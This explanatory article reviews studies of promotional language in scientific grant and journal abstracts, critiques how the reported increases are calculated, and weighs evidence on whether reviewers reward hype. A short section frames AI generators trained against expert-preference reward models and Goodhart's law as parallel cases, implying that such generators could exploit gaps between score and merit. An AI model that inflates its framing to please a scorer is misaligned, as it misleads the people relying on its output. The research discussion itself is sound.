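# Hype and Framing Inflation: How Scientists Adapt to Reviewers, and What That Suggests for AI Trained on Expert Preferences

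## What does it mean for scientists to write for reviewers?

Scientists write about most projects at least twice, first in a grant application and later in a paper. Other scientists review both, and their judgments largely determine which projects go ahead and which results get published in journals. Authors know this while they write. Linguists, medical researchers and people who study science itself have tried to measure how that knowledge shapes the text and, in some fields, the research. The question has recently become relevant to AI as well, because developers have begun training systems to propose research ideas that a model of expert opinion will rate highly.

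### Abstracts, peer review and grant panels

An abstract is the short summary at the start of a paper or grant application. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the manuscript rules that many medical journals follow. Its *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* notes that the abstract is the only substantive part of an article in many databases and the only part that many readers read. It adds that the information in abstracts often differs from that in the text.

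In peer review, outside experts, usually people who work on similar problems, critically assess a manuscript. They advise the editor, who decides whether to publish it. Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, an editor may ignore a favourable review or reject a paper without sending it out for review.

A grant panel does a similar job before the research exists. The best-studied case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, which drew on more than 31,000 volunteer reviewers in fiscal year 2025, according to NIH (2026). For most research grants with due dates since January 2025, reviewers have followed NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*. They give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research, which covers its significance and innovation, and another for rigor and feasibility. They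 also check that the team and its institution can do the work. Then, relying mostly on the application, they give an overall impact score, which is their estimate of how likely the project is to exert a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field.

NIH grants are hard to win and getting harder. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports 62,592 applications for research project grants and 8,161 awards, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.5% in 2024 and 21.3% in 2023. The number of awards fell again in fiscal 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). When about seven in eight applications fail, a small difference in score can decide whether a laboratory stays open.

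Scientists' careers depend on the same reviewer decisions. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries and weighted them by the number of researchers in each country. Research outputs are a criterion in 97% of policies and funding in 79%, while 61% use the number of publications. *Do German university medical centres promote robust and transparent research?* found that most of these centres' appointment and tenure rules reward grant money and journal impact factors (roughly, how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles). Unsurprisingly, then, scientists spend a lot of time persuading reviewers. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, put the time scientists spend seeking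 funding at 66 of 260 working days a year.

### Promotional language and the substitution test

Promotional language, or hype, is wording that a writer could remove or make neutral without changing the information in the sentence. Typical examples are "novel", "unique" and "unprecedented".

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, built the standard list of hype words. From the abstracts of 901,717 funded NIH projects, they picked out the adjectives whose frequency had changed significantly between 1985 and 2020. A linguist and a biomedical researcher then independently read at least 500 uses of each remaining adjective in context, or a third of its uses if the word was common. They marked an adjective as hype if they judged more than 30% of its uses promotional. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and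 0 is chance), and 139 adjectives passed. Most later studies reuse this list.

One sentence in that collection, from grant R01AG032179, describes the sharing of mouse strains and reagents as "a unique and key aspect of this program". Peng and colleagues used a substitution program to change this to "a specific and central aspect of this program". A panel member who read only the second version would learn the same things about the applicants' plans, but would probably be a little less impressed.

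Even this example is imperfect. Taken literally, "unique" is a factual claim that no other program shares its mice this way, and "specific" drops that claim. "Central" keeps much of the praise in "key". The replacements were drawn at random from a list of synonyms that a graduate student with experience in a university grants office had approved as neutral, and some are worse. An "imperative need" became a "necessary need". A "revolutionary innovation" became a "different innovation", while "game-changer" later in the same sentence survived because the lexicon contains only adjectives. The test is useful for thinking about a word but works less well as a mechanical procedure.

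Context is the other difficulty, since a list counts a word wherever it turns up. In grant applications "significant" mostly means "important". In published papers it mostly refers to a statistical result, as Millar's team warned when they carried the list over to journals in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023). Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025), in *Hype or not?*, tried to settle such cases with step-by-step rules. An annotator first asks whether the adjective makes a positive value judgment at all. If it does, the annotator looks for signs of promotion:

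- the word is hyperbolic in itself ("revolutionary")
- the sentence would lose nothing without it ("discovered a novel gene", since a discovered gene is new anyway)
- another word amplifies it ("truly novel")
- it stands in a pile of similar adjectives ("innovative and creative leader")
- the whole sentence reads like an advertisement.

An adjective does not count as hype if deleting it would substantially change the content, or if the sentence gives the reason for it, as in "The proposed study is innovative because no previous research has…". Three researchers applied these rules to 550 sentences and at first disagreed on 119. After discussion they still disagreed on 13, which they discarded. They judged only 18 of the remaining 49 uses of "novel" to be promotional. A raw count of "novel" therefore overstates the amount of hype at any one time, but it may still track the trend if the share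 of promotional uses stays about the same.

### Spin, emphasis and the case of "first"

Spin is a different fault: reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data warrant. The usual example comes from clinical trials, where researchers name in advance the primary outcome the trial is designed to test. Suppose a drug fails to lower the death rate, its primary outcome, but patients who took it slept better. An abstract that leads with the sleep result and barely mentions the deaths is spin, even if every adjective is neutral. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) gives this pattern as an example, along with interpreting a statistically nonsignificant result as showing an effect.

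Hype and spin overlap in practice, and the literature does not separate them consistently. Millar and colleagues treat hype as one mechanism of spin, and *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, a review of research on shoulder surgery, uses a classification that puts "linguistic spin or 'hype'" under misleading reporting. Keeping them separate is more useful. A reader can check for spin by comparing the claims with the data, but that check would not catch hype that misreports nothing, such as calling a sound and accurately reported result "exciting".

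Both are part of framing, which is how authors present a piece of work, as distinct from what they did and found. Framing includes which results they present first, how broad their claims are and how new they say the work is. Promotional adjectives are the part of framing that is easiest to count. Framing inflation is a rise over time in the strength of framing without a matching rise in the merit of the work. Establishing it requires measuring both framing and merit, and merit is much harder to measure.

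Some emphasis is honest and even required. ICMJE tells authors to stress what is new and important in a study, put the main findings first, note important limitations and avoid overinterpreting. NIH asks its reviewers whether a project applies novel concepts or methods, so an applicant who writes "novel" may just be answering that question. Peng and colleagues argue that promotional words can help convey the real merits of a new idea to busy readers. If they are right, the substitution test is incomplete, because a word that adds nothing to a sentence's content can still be a fairly reliable sign of a good project.

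The word "first" shows how hard it is to separate hype from description. In "the first aim" it only gives the order. In "the first study to measure this in children" it may be a plain fact that a reviewer wants to know. Batalo and colleagues nevertheless count such claims of priority as value judgments that need a closer look, and they judged 17 of 50 uses of "first" promotional. ICMJE advises authors to avoid claiming priority. That seems a sensible rule for editors, who can rarely verify such claims, but it doesn't make a true claim into hype. The substitution test can't settle whether a claim of priority is true, so that requires a search of the earlier literature.

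### How scores drift from merit

Funders and journals want good science but can observe only a score, so they use the score as a proxy. Economists and AI researchers call the problem with this Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Part of the effect needs no bad behaviour from anyone. Write the score of a proposal as

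score = merit + everything else,

where "everything else" includes the polish of the prose, the mood of the panel and luck. Suppose that the two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across applications. Then a proposal that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in merit. A panel that funds only the very top scores will select strongly for merit and just as strongly for everything else.

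Authors then respond to reviewers' preferences. Imagine that proposals with new ideas tend to contain the word "novel", and that reviewers have learned, perhaps without noticing, to favour it. An applicant with an ordinary idea can easily add the word without making the idea any newer. Once most applicants do this, the word no longer distinguishes one proposal from another, and those who leave it out may look as if they have nothing new to offer. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant in which these steps correspond to different kinds of failure. *Regressional* failure is the arithmetic above. *Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Extremal* failure occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, and *adversarial* failure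 when people deliberately game the measure.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between measure and goal, and that optimising the measure can work against the goal if very large gaps are common enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that merit and the gap are independent, which suits the case of grants, where good scientists may also be good at selling. They found that the dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare. Spun or selectively reported results are more worrying than adjectives, though harder to count, because they can open a much larger gap, whereas adjectives can presumably open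 only a modest one.

Authors can arrive at the same text by different routes, and some adapt to reviewers on purpose. In *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, Stacey Patterson, vice president for research at Florida State University, told applicants in September 2025 that importance is the "score-driving criterion" in NIH's new framework (Patterson, 2025). She said the overall score cannot be better than the score for importance, and advised them to put significance first. NIH describes the framework more loosely in public, noting that an application need not be strong in every category. The coaching relies on a theory of how reviewers behave, and universities have good reason to want that theory to be accurate.

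Other authors just imitate successful proposals. A doctoral student drafting a first proposal copies the structure and vocabulary of one that won, and may sincerely believe that this is what scientific prose sounds like. In the medical literature, *Spin in dental publications* defines spin as intentional or unintentional, and lists ignorance and unconscious bias among its causes, along with financial gain. Selection alone can also shift the average style, without any scientist changing how they write. If panels slightly favour promotional writers, those writers win more grants, stay in science and train more students.

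The difference affects which remedies will work. Calculating authors will probably respond quickly when the scoring rules change. For some years, imitators will keep copying proposals that won under the old rules, and telling them to be honest won't do much, because they don't think they are exaggerating. Word counts look the same in all three cases.

### Preference models and generators

A preference model is an AI model trained on people's judgments, or on traces of them such as citations, to predict which of two works people would prefer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) describes one trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to pick the paper with more citations. A generator is the model that writes the ideas or papers. Developers train or select it to produce work that the preference model rates highly, and a preference model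 in that role is called a reward model. Developers have long tuned chat assistants this way, against models of what human raters like. People look to human peer review as a precedent because the preference model corresponds to the review panel, the generator corresponds to the applicant, and a score stands in for merit in both systems. Scientists have been writing for evaluators for decades, so their papers and proposals give some idea of which gaps between score and merit are easy to find. Some of this writing is also training data. Tong and colleagues' preference model uses only titles and abstracts, where authors have the most reason to promote their work.

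## How much has promotional language in science increased?

Promotional adjectives roughly doubled as a share of the words in successful NIH grant abstracts between 1985 and 2020. Nearly everyone who has counted such words in scientific writing has found an increase, whether in orthopaedic journals or in 17 million papers from 23 fields. Published estimates of the increase range from about 50% to more than 1,000%. Much of this variation comes from differences in method, because some researchers count abstracts that contain these words, some count the words themselves and some average percentages.

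### The main counts

Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust", "promising" and "unprecedented". The share of records with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose from an average of 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014, and all 25 words became more common. The share with at least one of 25 negative words, such as "disappointing" and "futile", rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, while the share with neutral words, such as "blood" and "patient", did not rise. They calculated that if the trend continued, "novel" would appear in every record by 2123.

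Millar and colleagues counted uses per million words, so longer abstracts alone would not raise the figure. In their NIH grant abstracts, 130 of the 139 promotional adjectives rose by a combined 7,690 uses per million words, while the other nine fell by a combined 686. "Novel" rose the most (1,054), followed by "critical", "key", "innovative" and "scientific". Adjectives overall made up about 104,000 of every million words in both 1985 and 2020, so applicants seem to have replaced plainer adjectives with promotional ones.

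The same team then searched for the listed words in 2,394,480 journal abstracts from NIH-funded research, in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*. Of the 139 words, 133 became more common and six became less common. Yearly use in journals and grants moved together at least moderately closely for 114 words, and in opposite directions for three ("significant", "greatest" and "detailed"). The team suggests that scientists carry the language of their applications over into their papers. That's plausible, since much of the same material goes into both. But any two series that rise for 35 years will correlate, and the study has no comparison group of papers written without NIH money.

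Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, applied the list beyond medicine. They started with nearly 30 million journal articles from Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, and dropped those with no usable abstract or no references. Among the remaining 17 million, the share of abstract words on the list rose gradually from 2000 in all 23 fields, then faster after 2022, as AI writing tools spread. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, and the rate in mathematics was lower than in most fields.

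| Count | Texts | Words counted | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinkers and colleagues | PubMed titles and abstracts | 25 positive words | 1974–2014 | records with at least one: 2.0% to 17.5% |
| Millar and colleagues | 901,717 funded NIH grant abstracts | 139 adjectives | 1985–2020 | net gain of about 7,000 per million words; abstracts with at least one: 72% to 97% |
| *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* | 2,394,480 abstracts of NIH-funded papers | the same 139 | 1985–2020 | net gain of about 5,200 per million words |
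| Cunningham and colleagues | 17 million papers, all fields | the same 139 | 2000–2024 | higher rate per word in all 23 fields |

Smaller counts mostly show an increase too. Edlinger, Buchrieser and Wood tracked 35 words through 2.3 million abstracts from 1980 to 2020 and found a steeper rise in psychology than in biology or physics, according to a summary by Stewart-Williams. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the rate of promotional words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024, though AI writing tools were in use during the last two of those years.

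Changes in how confident scientists sound provide related evidence that doesn't depend on lists of adjectives. Millar's team also found that NIH applicants used "possibly", "probably" and "perhaps" less often over the same period, and verbs such as "demonstrate" and "establish" more often. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, cite similar declines in cautious wording in the journal *Science* and in biochemistry papers.

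### Why the same rise has several sizes

The most quoted number is the 880% from Vinkers and colleagues, which both the paper and Retraction Watch's *Do science findings feel more novel, robust?* (2015) describe as an increase. The rise was from 2.0% to 17.5%, so the final level is roughly 880% *of* the starting level, and the increase is about 780%. "Nearly nine times as common" is a safer description. The paper may also calculate its percentages inconsistently. For a selection of 20 high-impact journals, it gives a rise from 1.1% to 8.9% as 674%, which fits a true increase better than a ratio. As multiples, the two rises are about nine and about eight, a much smaller difference than that between 880% and 674%.

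The NIH grant figures are even easier to misread. Millar and colleagues report that the 130 rising adjectives grew by an average of 1,378%. Peng and colleagues count all 139 words together and find about 6,000 uses per million words in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, a rise of a little under 120%. Both figures are correct. They differ because the average gives every word the same weight, however rare it is, while the total gives every use of a word the same weight.

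Two words from the journal study show how this works. "Scalable" rose by 19,964%, which sounds enormous but amounts to 22 extra uses per million words. "Important" rose by only 139%, which amounts to 414 extra uses. Working backwards gives the starting rates:

| | Start (per million words) | 2020 (per million words) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalable | 0.1 | 22 | +19,964% |
| important | 298 | 712 | +139% |
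| both words together | 298 | 734 | +146% |

The average of the two percentages is about 10,050%, but together the two words appear in these abstracts only about two and a half times as often as before. The average is that high almost entirely because of "scalable", which accounts for almost none of the additional uses.

Percentage increases for rare words are also sensitive to small changes in the starting count. "Sustainable" occurred once in the 1985 grant abstracts and had risen by 25,157% in 2020. If one more applicant had used it in 1985, the rise would have been about half that. For the 19 adjectives that did not occur in 1985, Millar and colleagues measured growth from the first year in which the word appeared, so the starting values are necessarily close to zero. The standard deviation of the 130 increases, 3,132%, is more than twice their mean, which suggests that a few very large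 increases dominate the average.

Readers easily confuse the two numbers. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Promotional “hype” language has increased substantially in NIH grant applications* describes the extra 7,690 uses per million as "a nearly 1400% increase", and Asian Scientist's *How Scientists Are ‘Hyping’ Their Research Proposals* does the same with the journal figures. A 1,400% increase can't be right, because a rise of that size from 6,000 would give 90,000 promotional words per million, almost as many as all adjectives combined.

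The doubling is the better summary figure. NIH abstracts in this collection average about 395 words, so a typical one went from two or three promotional adjectives to about five. The journal study reports changes but no overall starting level, though its totals allow a rough estimate. The 139 words made up about 6,000 of every million words over the whole period, and their frequency rose by about 5,200 per million between 1985 and 2020. If the rise was fairly steady, the rate in journals at least doubled too.

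### General English, longer abstracts and a changing mix of journals

Scientists might simply be following a wider shift towards enthusiastic English, but that shift would have to be far stronger than the one in books to explain most of the rise. Vinkers and colleagues found that their 25 positive words became 46% more common in Google's collection of digitised books between 1975 and 2009. That is small next to the ninefold rise in papers, though the comparison is rough because the figure for books is a frequency per word and the figure for papers is a share of records. Business plans or job applications would be a closer match for abstracts than books are, since their writers also have about a page to win over a stranger. Millar and colleagues note that news media moved towards more subjective and emotional language over the same years, so science was probably not alone.

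Longer abstracts are a more serious problem for studies that count how many abstracts contain at least one promotional word. If one word in every thousand were always promotional, an abstract of 100 words would have about a 10% chance of containing one, and an abstract of 200 words about an 18% chance. Doubling the length of abstracts would therefore nearly double the share with hype, even if scientists used promotional words at the same rate. Vinkers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for length, but argue that longer abstracts would have raised the counts for neutral words as well. That helps, but words like "patient" and "disease" are so common in medicine that many records must have contained one from the start, which leaves less room for a rise.

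Missing abstracts could also exaggerate the rise. The PubMed count divides by all records, including those with only a title, which have very few words to search. *Bad and Good(-ish) News on the Abstract Spin Cycle*, a post on Hilda Bastian's blog Absolutely Maybe, notes that PubMed records generally had no abstracts before 1975, one year after the count begins. If coverage was still patchy in the late 1970s, the starting level is too low. But to explain the whole rise, longer abstracts and better coverage would together need to have increased the text per record about ninefold. If they increased it threefold, which seems generous, positive words still became about three times as common as a share of all words.

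In orthopaedic surgery, the number of promotional adjectives per abstract rose mostly because abstracts got longer. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, applied the 139-word lexicon to 112,916 abstracts from a fixed set of 18 journals. They found a 136% rise between 1985 and 2020, from 1.1 promotional adjectives per abstract to 2.6. But abstracts also became about twice as long, and the rate per million words rose by only 913. Adding up the paper's figures for each type of word implies that this rate went from about 8,500 in 1985 to 9,400 in 2020, a rise of about 11%.

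Even the 11% may be too high, since "significant" and "systematic" contribute 566 of the 913, and both have ordinary technical uses in surgical papers. Halvorson and colleagues repeated their analysis without these two words and "rigorous" and still found a rise from 0.9 to 2.0 per abstract, but that check has the same length problem. Reported uses of "dire" also fell by 152 per million words, though surgeons in 1985 are unlikely to have used it that often. More likely, the automatic search also matched letters inside longer words, such as "direct". That would also explain why "top", which appears inside "postoperative", gained 239. These results are a weak basis for any claim about surgeons' style, in either direction.

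The NIH and Semantic Scholar counts divide by the number of words, so length does not inflate them in this way. They remain open to changes in who is writing. Vinkers and colleagues found that authors based outside Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States used more positive words, and science has become more international since the 1970s, which would raise the average even if no individual changed. New journals with looser editing could do the same. Three findings suggest that this is only part of the story:

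- In the 20 high-impact journals the share of records with positive words also rose about eightfold, though more slowly than elsewhere in the last ten years.
- Cunningham and colleagues found the increase within each of 23 fields, so it can't come from fast-growing fields that always had a promotional style.
- All the grant abstracts come from one group of funders with an elaborate review system, which makes a change in standards of editing an unlikely cause there.

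None of these checks follows individual scientists over time, so they can't distinguish authors who changed their style from newcomers who already wrote differently.

### What the word lists catch

The 139-word lexicon was a big improvement on its predecessors because Millar and colleagues selected candidate words by whether their frequency had changed, up or down. An early count, Fraser and Martin's *Marketing data* (2009), began with adjectives they "had noticed appearing with increasing frequency", so it was very likely to show a rise.

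Their procedure still favours finding a rise. They decided whether a word was promotional by reading how applicants used it in 2020, so a promotional word popular in 1985 that had died out by then would have left few or no sentences to read. The list also leaves out promotional words whose use held steady. "Excellent" appears to be one of them, since Millar and colleagues use "an excellent track record" to illustrate hype, yet the word is not on the list. Including such words would show a higher starting level and a smaller percentage rise.

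Tests with other word lists give some reassurance. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their analysis with a merged list of 80 words from two other research groups and got very similar results. A small test by Vinkers and colleagues comes closest to avoiding the selection problem. They took six words, including "breakthrough" and "miracle", from an article about news coverage of cancer drugs, where the words had been chosen for a different purpose, and found that their use had also increased.

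Another problem is that many listed words also have ordinary meanings. "Robust" can describe a statistical method that tolerates bad data, and "supportive" often refers to supportive care. In Absolutely Maybe, Bastian raises both examples and also objects to "diverse", "interdisciplinary", "reproducible" and "systematic" in the longer list, but still concludes that hype is probably escalating. Technical meanings cause more trouble when the list is used on texts other than grant applications. Stavrova and colleagues used it on papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, where "stellar" may refer to stars, and they reran their analyses without the abstracts that had the most listed words. "Robust" can't be driving the trend in PubMed, because Vinkers and colleagues removed it along with "novel", "innovative" and "unprecedented", the four words that rose fastest, and the remaining words still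 became more than five times as common.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the 139 words behave like a single scale. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the items on a scale rise and fall together, was between 0.53 and 0.63 in their three sets of grant applications. They call this acceptable, but many researchers would want at least 0.7. These values probably mean that the list mixes several habits, such as stressing urgency, praising the team and claiming novelty, which don't always occur together. The list also gives "novel" and "revolutionary" equal weight.

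Batalo and colleagues tested how well people agree on whether individual uses of the 11 adjectives in the novelty group are hype. Pairwise kappa values among their three annotators were between 0.60 and 0.78 before discussion and between 0.94 and 0.98 after it, but the higher values mostly reflect that the annotators had talked through their disagreements. They marked every use of "groundbreaking", "revolutionary", "unparalleled" and "unprecedented" as hype, which their rules made almost automatic. For the other seven words they marked 192 of 337 uses (57%), with "innovative" the highest at 82%.

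They then tested people and software on about 108 sentences, a fifth of the total. Always answering "hype" would have been right 73% of the time. A fourth researcher, who had not seen the rules, matched the annotators on 82% of the sentences. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 86% after training on the rest of the data, and GPT-4o mini, a general chat model, reached 83% with only a short definition. The gap between BERT and the fourth researcher was four sentences. The researcher missed eight promotional uses, six of them involving the word "latest". Newer models would probably score higher, but the scores measure agreement with the shared opinion of three people about a few hundred sentences.

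Interpreting the trend depends on whether each word is still used promotionally as often as before. Millar and colleagues suggest that it may not be, because words lose force with overuse, a process linguists call semantic bleaching. By 2020 "novel" appeared in 36% of NIH abstracts and "critical" in 25%, and the team thinks the two are coming to mean simply "new" and "important". Of the adjectives on the list, the plainer words "important" and "major" declined most in grant abstracts. *Mapping ceramics research and its evolution* (2015) reports that words such as "innovative" and "remarkable" became steadily more common over forty years of ceramics papers while "new" declined.

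If an applicant in 1985 wrote "a new method" where one in 2020 writes "a novel method", and both meant the same thing, the count rises without any increase in promotion, because "new" is not on the list. This substitution can explain only part of the increase. Even if every additional "novel" in the grant abstracts replaced a "new", the other words on the list would still have gained about 6,000 uses per million, close to the 1985 total for the whole list. Some of those uses may also have little promotional force, but annotators would have to read abstracts from the 1980s under the same rules to find out how many. Batalo and colleagues annotated only sentences from 2016 to 2020.

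## Do reviewers reward promotional language?

Grant panels more often fund proposals with more promotional words, even when the applicants have similar records. The difference is modest for a typical proposal, and these studies can't show that the words cause it. The evidence on journals is thinner because researchers rarely see rejected manuscripts. The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in which a slanted abstract changed how experts rated a treatment.

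### Funded and rejected proposals

Millar's team counted words only in applications that had won funding, so we can't tell from their figures whether promotional language helped applicants win it. Peng and colleagues included rejected applications too. They had the full text of 13,520 proposals sent to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, between 2015 and 2022. The foundation funded 16.8% of them. They added 2,649 proposals to NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), all from one research university.

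For each proposal, they calculated the share of words that were on the 139-word list. The median was about 1%, or one promotional word every four sentences. In the first and last 500 words, it was one every three sentences. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of success changed with the share of promotional words, holding constant 13 features of the proposal and the applicant, including readability, length, the amount requested, age, gender, publications, citations and past grants. The model also allowed for differences between years, programmes and types of grant.

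In the Danish data, one more percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance itself rises by less than 46%. For an average Danish proposal of 2,859 words with 1% promotional words, the model predicts a 14.8% chance of funding, which gives odds of 0.148/0.852, or about 0.174. With 2% promotional words, or about 29 more, the predicted odds are about 0.253 and the predicted chance is about 20%.

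That is a big change in style, however. According to Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, the standard deviation across proposals is about 0.4 percentage points, so most proposals lie between 0.6% and 1.4%. Applying the 46% figure across that range gives smaller differences:

| Promotional words in a 2,859-word proposal | Share of text | Predicted chance of funding |
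|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.6% | 13.0% |
| 29 | 1.0% | 14.8% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 16.8% |
| 57 | 2.0% | 20.2% |

The paper's headline claim, that promotional language is associated with up to a doubling of the probability of funding, comes from comparing the probabilities at the lowest and highest levels of promotional language (11% and 21%), where there are few proposals. Qiu's team found that, on raw averages, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded Danish proposals and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word per proposal. At NIH the figures were 0.93% and 0.89%, a difference of three or four words in a much longer document, so in neither case could a reader tell funded proposals from rejected ones by their promotional words.

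The American proposals in Peng's study show a similar but less certain pattern. An increase of one percentage point in promotional language was associated with about 34% higher odds of funding, and few of these proposals contained more than 2%.

Peng and colleagues also report that a proposal with the median share of promotional words does worse than average (14.8% against 16.8%), but this gap is probably a product of their method and not a penalty for ordinary prose. Funded and rejected proposals both average about 1% promotional words, so a proposal with 1% should do about as well as the average proposal. The 14.8% is most likely the prediction for an applicant who is also average in every other respect, while a minority of applicants with very strong records raise the actual success rate.

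### Merit or packaging?

The 13 controls cover the applicant and the text, but none measures the quality of the science. If applicants write more enthusiastically about better projects, panels could be rewarding the projects rather than the adjectives. Brian Uzzi, the senior researcher on the study, goes further in Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), arguing that promotional words direct reviewers to merits they might otherwise miss, as an untrained hiker misses animal tracks. When asked whether scientists should deliberately use more of these words to win support for innovative work, Uzzi answered, "I would say yes."

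The main support for this reading is that proposals with more promotional words also scored higher on reference-based novelty, which measures how unusual the combinations of journals in a reference list are compared with chance. Among the 11,550 Danish proposals for which Peng and colleagues could calculate this score, each extra percentage point of promotional words went with a score 1.4 points higher. Funded proposals with more promotional words also seem to have led to papers in higher-impact journals. The model's estimate of those journals' average impact factor rises from 6.9 for a proposal with 1% promotional words to 8.6 for one with 2%.

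Kellogg Insight makes these links sound stronger than they are. It describes proposals with 2% promotional words as 54% more innovative than the average proposal, based on a predicted score of 12.3 against the median of 7.99. But the model already predicts 11.0 for a proposal with 1%, presumably because a few very high scores pull predictions above the median. Going from 1% to 2% raises the predicted score by about 12%. The same comparison reduces the 51% gain in impact factor to about 25%. A typical proposal differs from the median novelty score by about six points, so the number of adjectives is a very weak predictor of how novel any one proposal is.

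A bigger problem for the view that panels reward merit revealed by promotional words is that reference-based novelty did not predict funding in the same Danish data. If the words helped by alerting panels to novel combinations of ideas, novel proposals should have done better. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that grants tend to favour conventional ideas. Together, their results suggest that describing a project as novel improves its chances of funding even though novelty on this measure does not.

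Uzzi's reading could still be right, because unusual reference lists are only one kind of merit. The 139 words also include "rigorous", "experienced" and "unmet", which describe methods, teams and needs, and panels may be right to reward those. The later impact factors are better evidence for that reading, but a scientist who writes promotional proposals probably writes promotional papers too, and journal editors may like the style as much as panels do.

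Peng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the words with their substitution program, but they tested a sentiment classifier, not reviewers. They scored each proposal before and after the substitutions with SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, which they had fine-tuned on about a thousand sentences that three people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. When they replaced every promotional word, the positive score fell for 92% of the NIH proposals and 88% of the NSF ones. A drop was close to inevitable because they chose neutral replacements. They also tested each proposal over 100 random rewrites, which can detect even a tiny drop if it is consistent. The three raters often disagreed on the labels, with kappa values between 0.29 and 0.53 for each pair.

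One of their own checks also counts against sentiment as the explanation. Positive sentiment predicted funding on its own, but not once the model included the share of promotional words, which still predicted funding. If the words worked by making a proposal sound positive, we would expect some of their effect to shift to the sentiment score. That didn't happen, though the sentiment classifier may be too noisy to pick it up.

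Millar's team reads the association differently and worries that hype could bias how reviewers evaluate grants, according to Chemistry World. Both readings could be right, since promotional words could be a weak sign of a good project that reviewers treat as a strong one. The two sides differ on whether panels give the words more weight than they deserve, and only an experiment with real reviewers could settle that. Researchers would send the same proposals to different reviewers, leaving the promotional words in for some and removing them for others.

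*Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* describes the closest thing to that experiment, a field trial at the Dutch Research Council. In an early-career competition for awards of €800,000, a random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The two halves' rankings did not detectably differ. If a panel ranks applicants the same way without reading their full proposals, the adjectives in those proposals can't matter much, and it is harder to believe that 29 extra words could by themselves lift a proposal's chances by five points. The trial doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the summaries could also contain promotional language, and one competition for early-career researchers may not resemble others.

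### Who writes this way

The paper by Qiu and colleagues covers 9,096 biomedical proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 2,439 NIH applications from Northwestern University, and finds nearly the same odds ratios as Peng's (1.47 and 1.51 per percentage point). The two papers share four authors and much of their data, so this is not an independent confirmation of the funding result. Qiu's paper adds that the youngest applicants used the most promotional words (1.2% of their text) and the oldest the fewest (0.8%). Those asking for the most money used more than those asking for the least (1.1% against 0.9%), and men used slightly more than women (1.0% against 0.9%), though men and women did not differ among the youngest applicants.

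The association between promotional language and funding grew when the model added controls, including applicants' records, from an odds ratio of about 1.32 with no controls to 1.46 with all of them. This helps to rule out the explanation that well-known scientists write more boldly and would have won the money anyway, because the association should then have shrunk. Younger applicants used more promotional words and presumably have thinner records, which had hidden part of the association.

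The study can't show whether scientists tone down their language as they get older or whether younger generations learned a different style. In the second case, the average use of promotional language will keep rising as older scientists retire, even if no one changes how they write.

Even if the whole association were causal, the gender gap of 0.1 percentage points in grants would change the chance of funding by only about half a percentage point. In published papers, the gap varies by journal. Lerchenmueller, Sorenson and Jena (2019), in *Gender differences in how scientists present the importance of their research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 101,720 clinical papers for the 25 positive words that Vinkers and colleagues had used. At least one appeared in 10.9% of papers whose first and last authors were both women and in 12.2% of the others. Most of this difference came from journals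 with an impact factor above 10, where the figures were 10.7% and 12.9%. Across 6.2 million life-science papers, the overall relative gap was under 1% and could have been due to chance, but there was again a gap in the high-impact journals.

It's hard to say where the gap arises, because the researchers saw only published abstracts, which reviewers and editors had already shaped. Women might submit more modest text, or editors might tone down women's claims more often. The researchers found no such gap in the papers' introductions.

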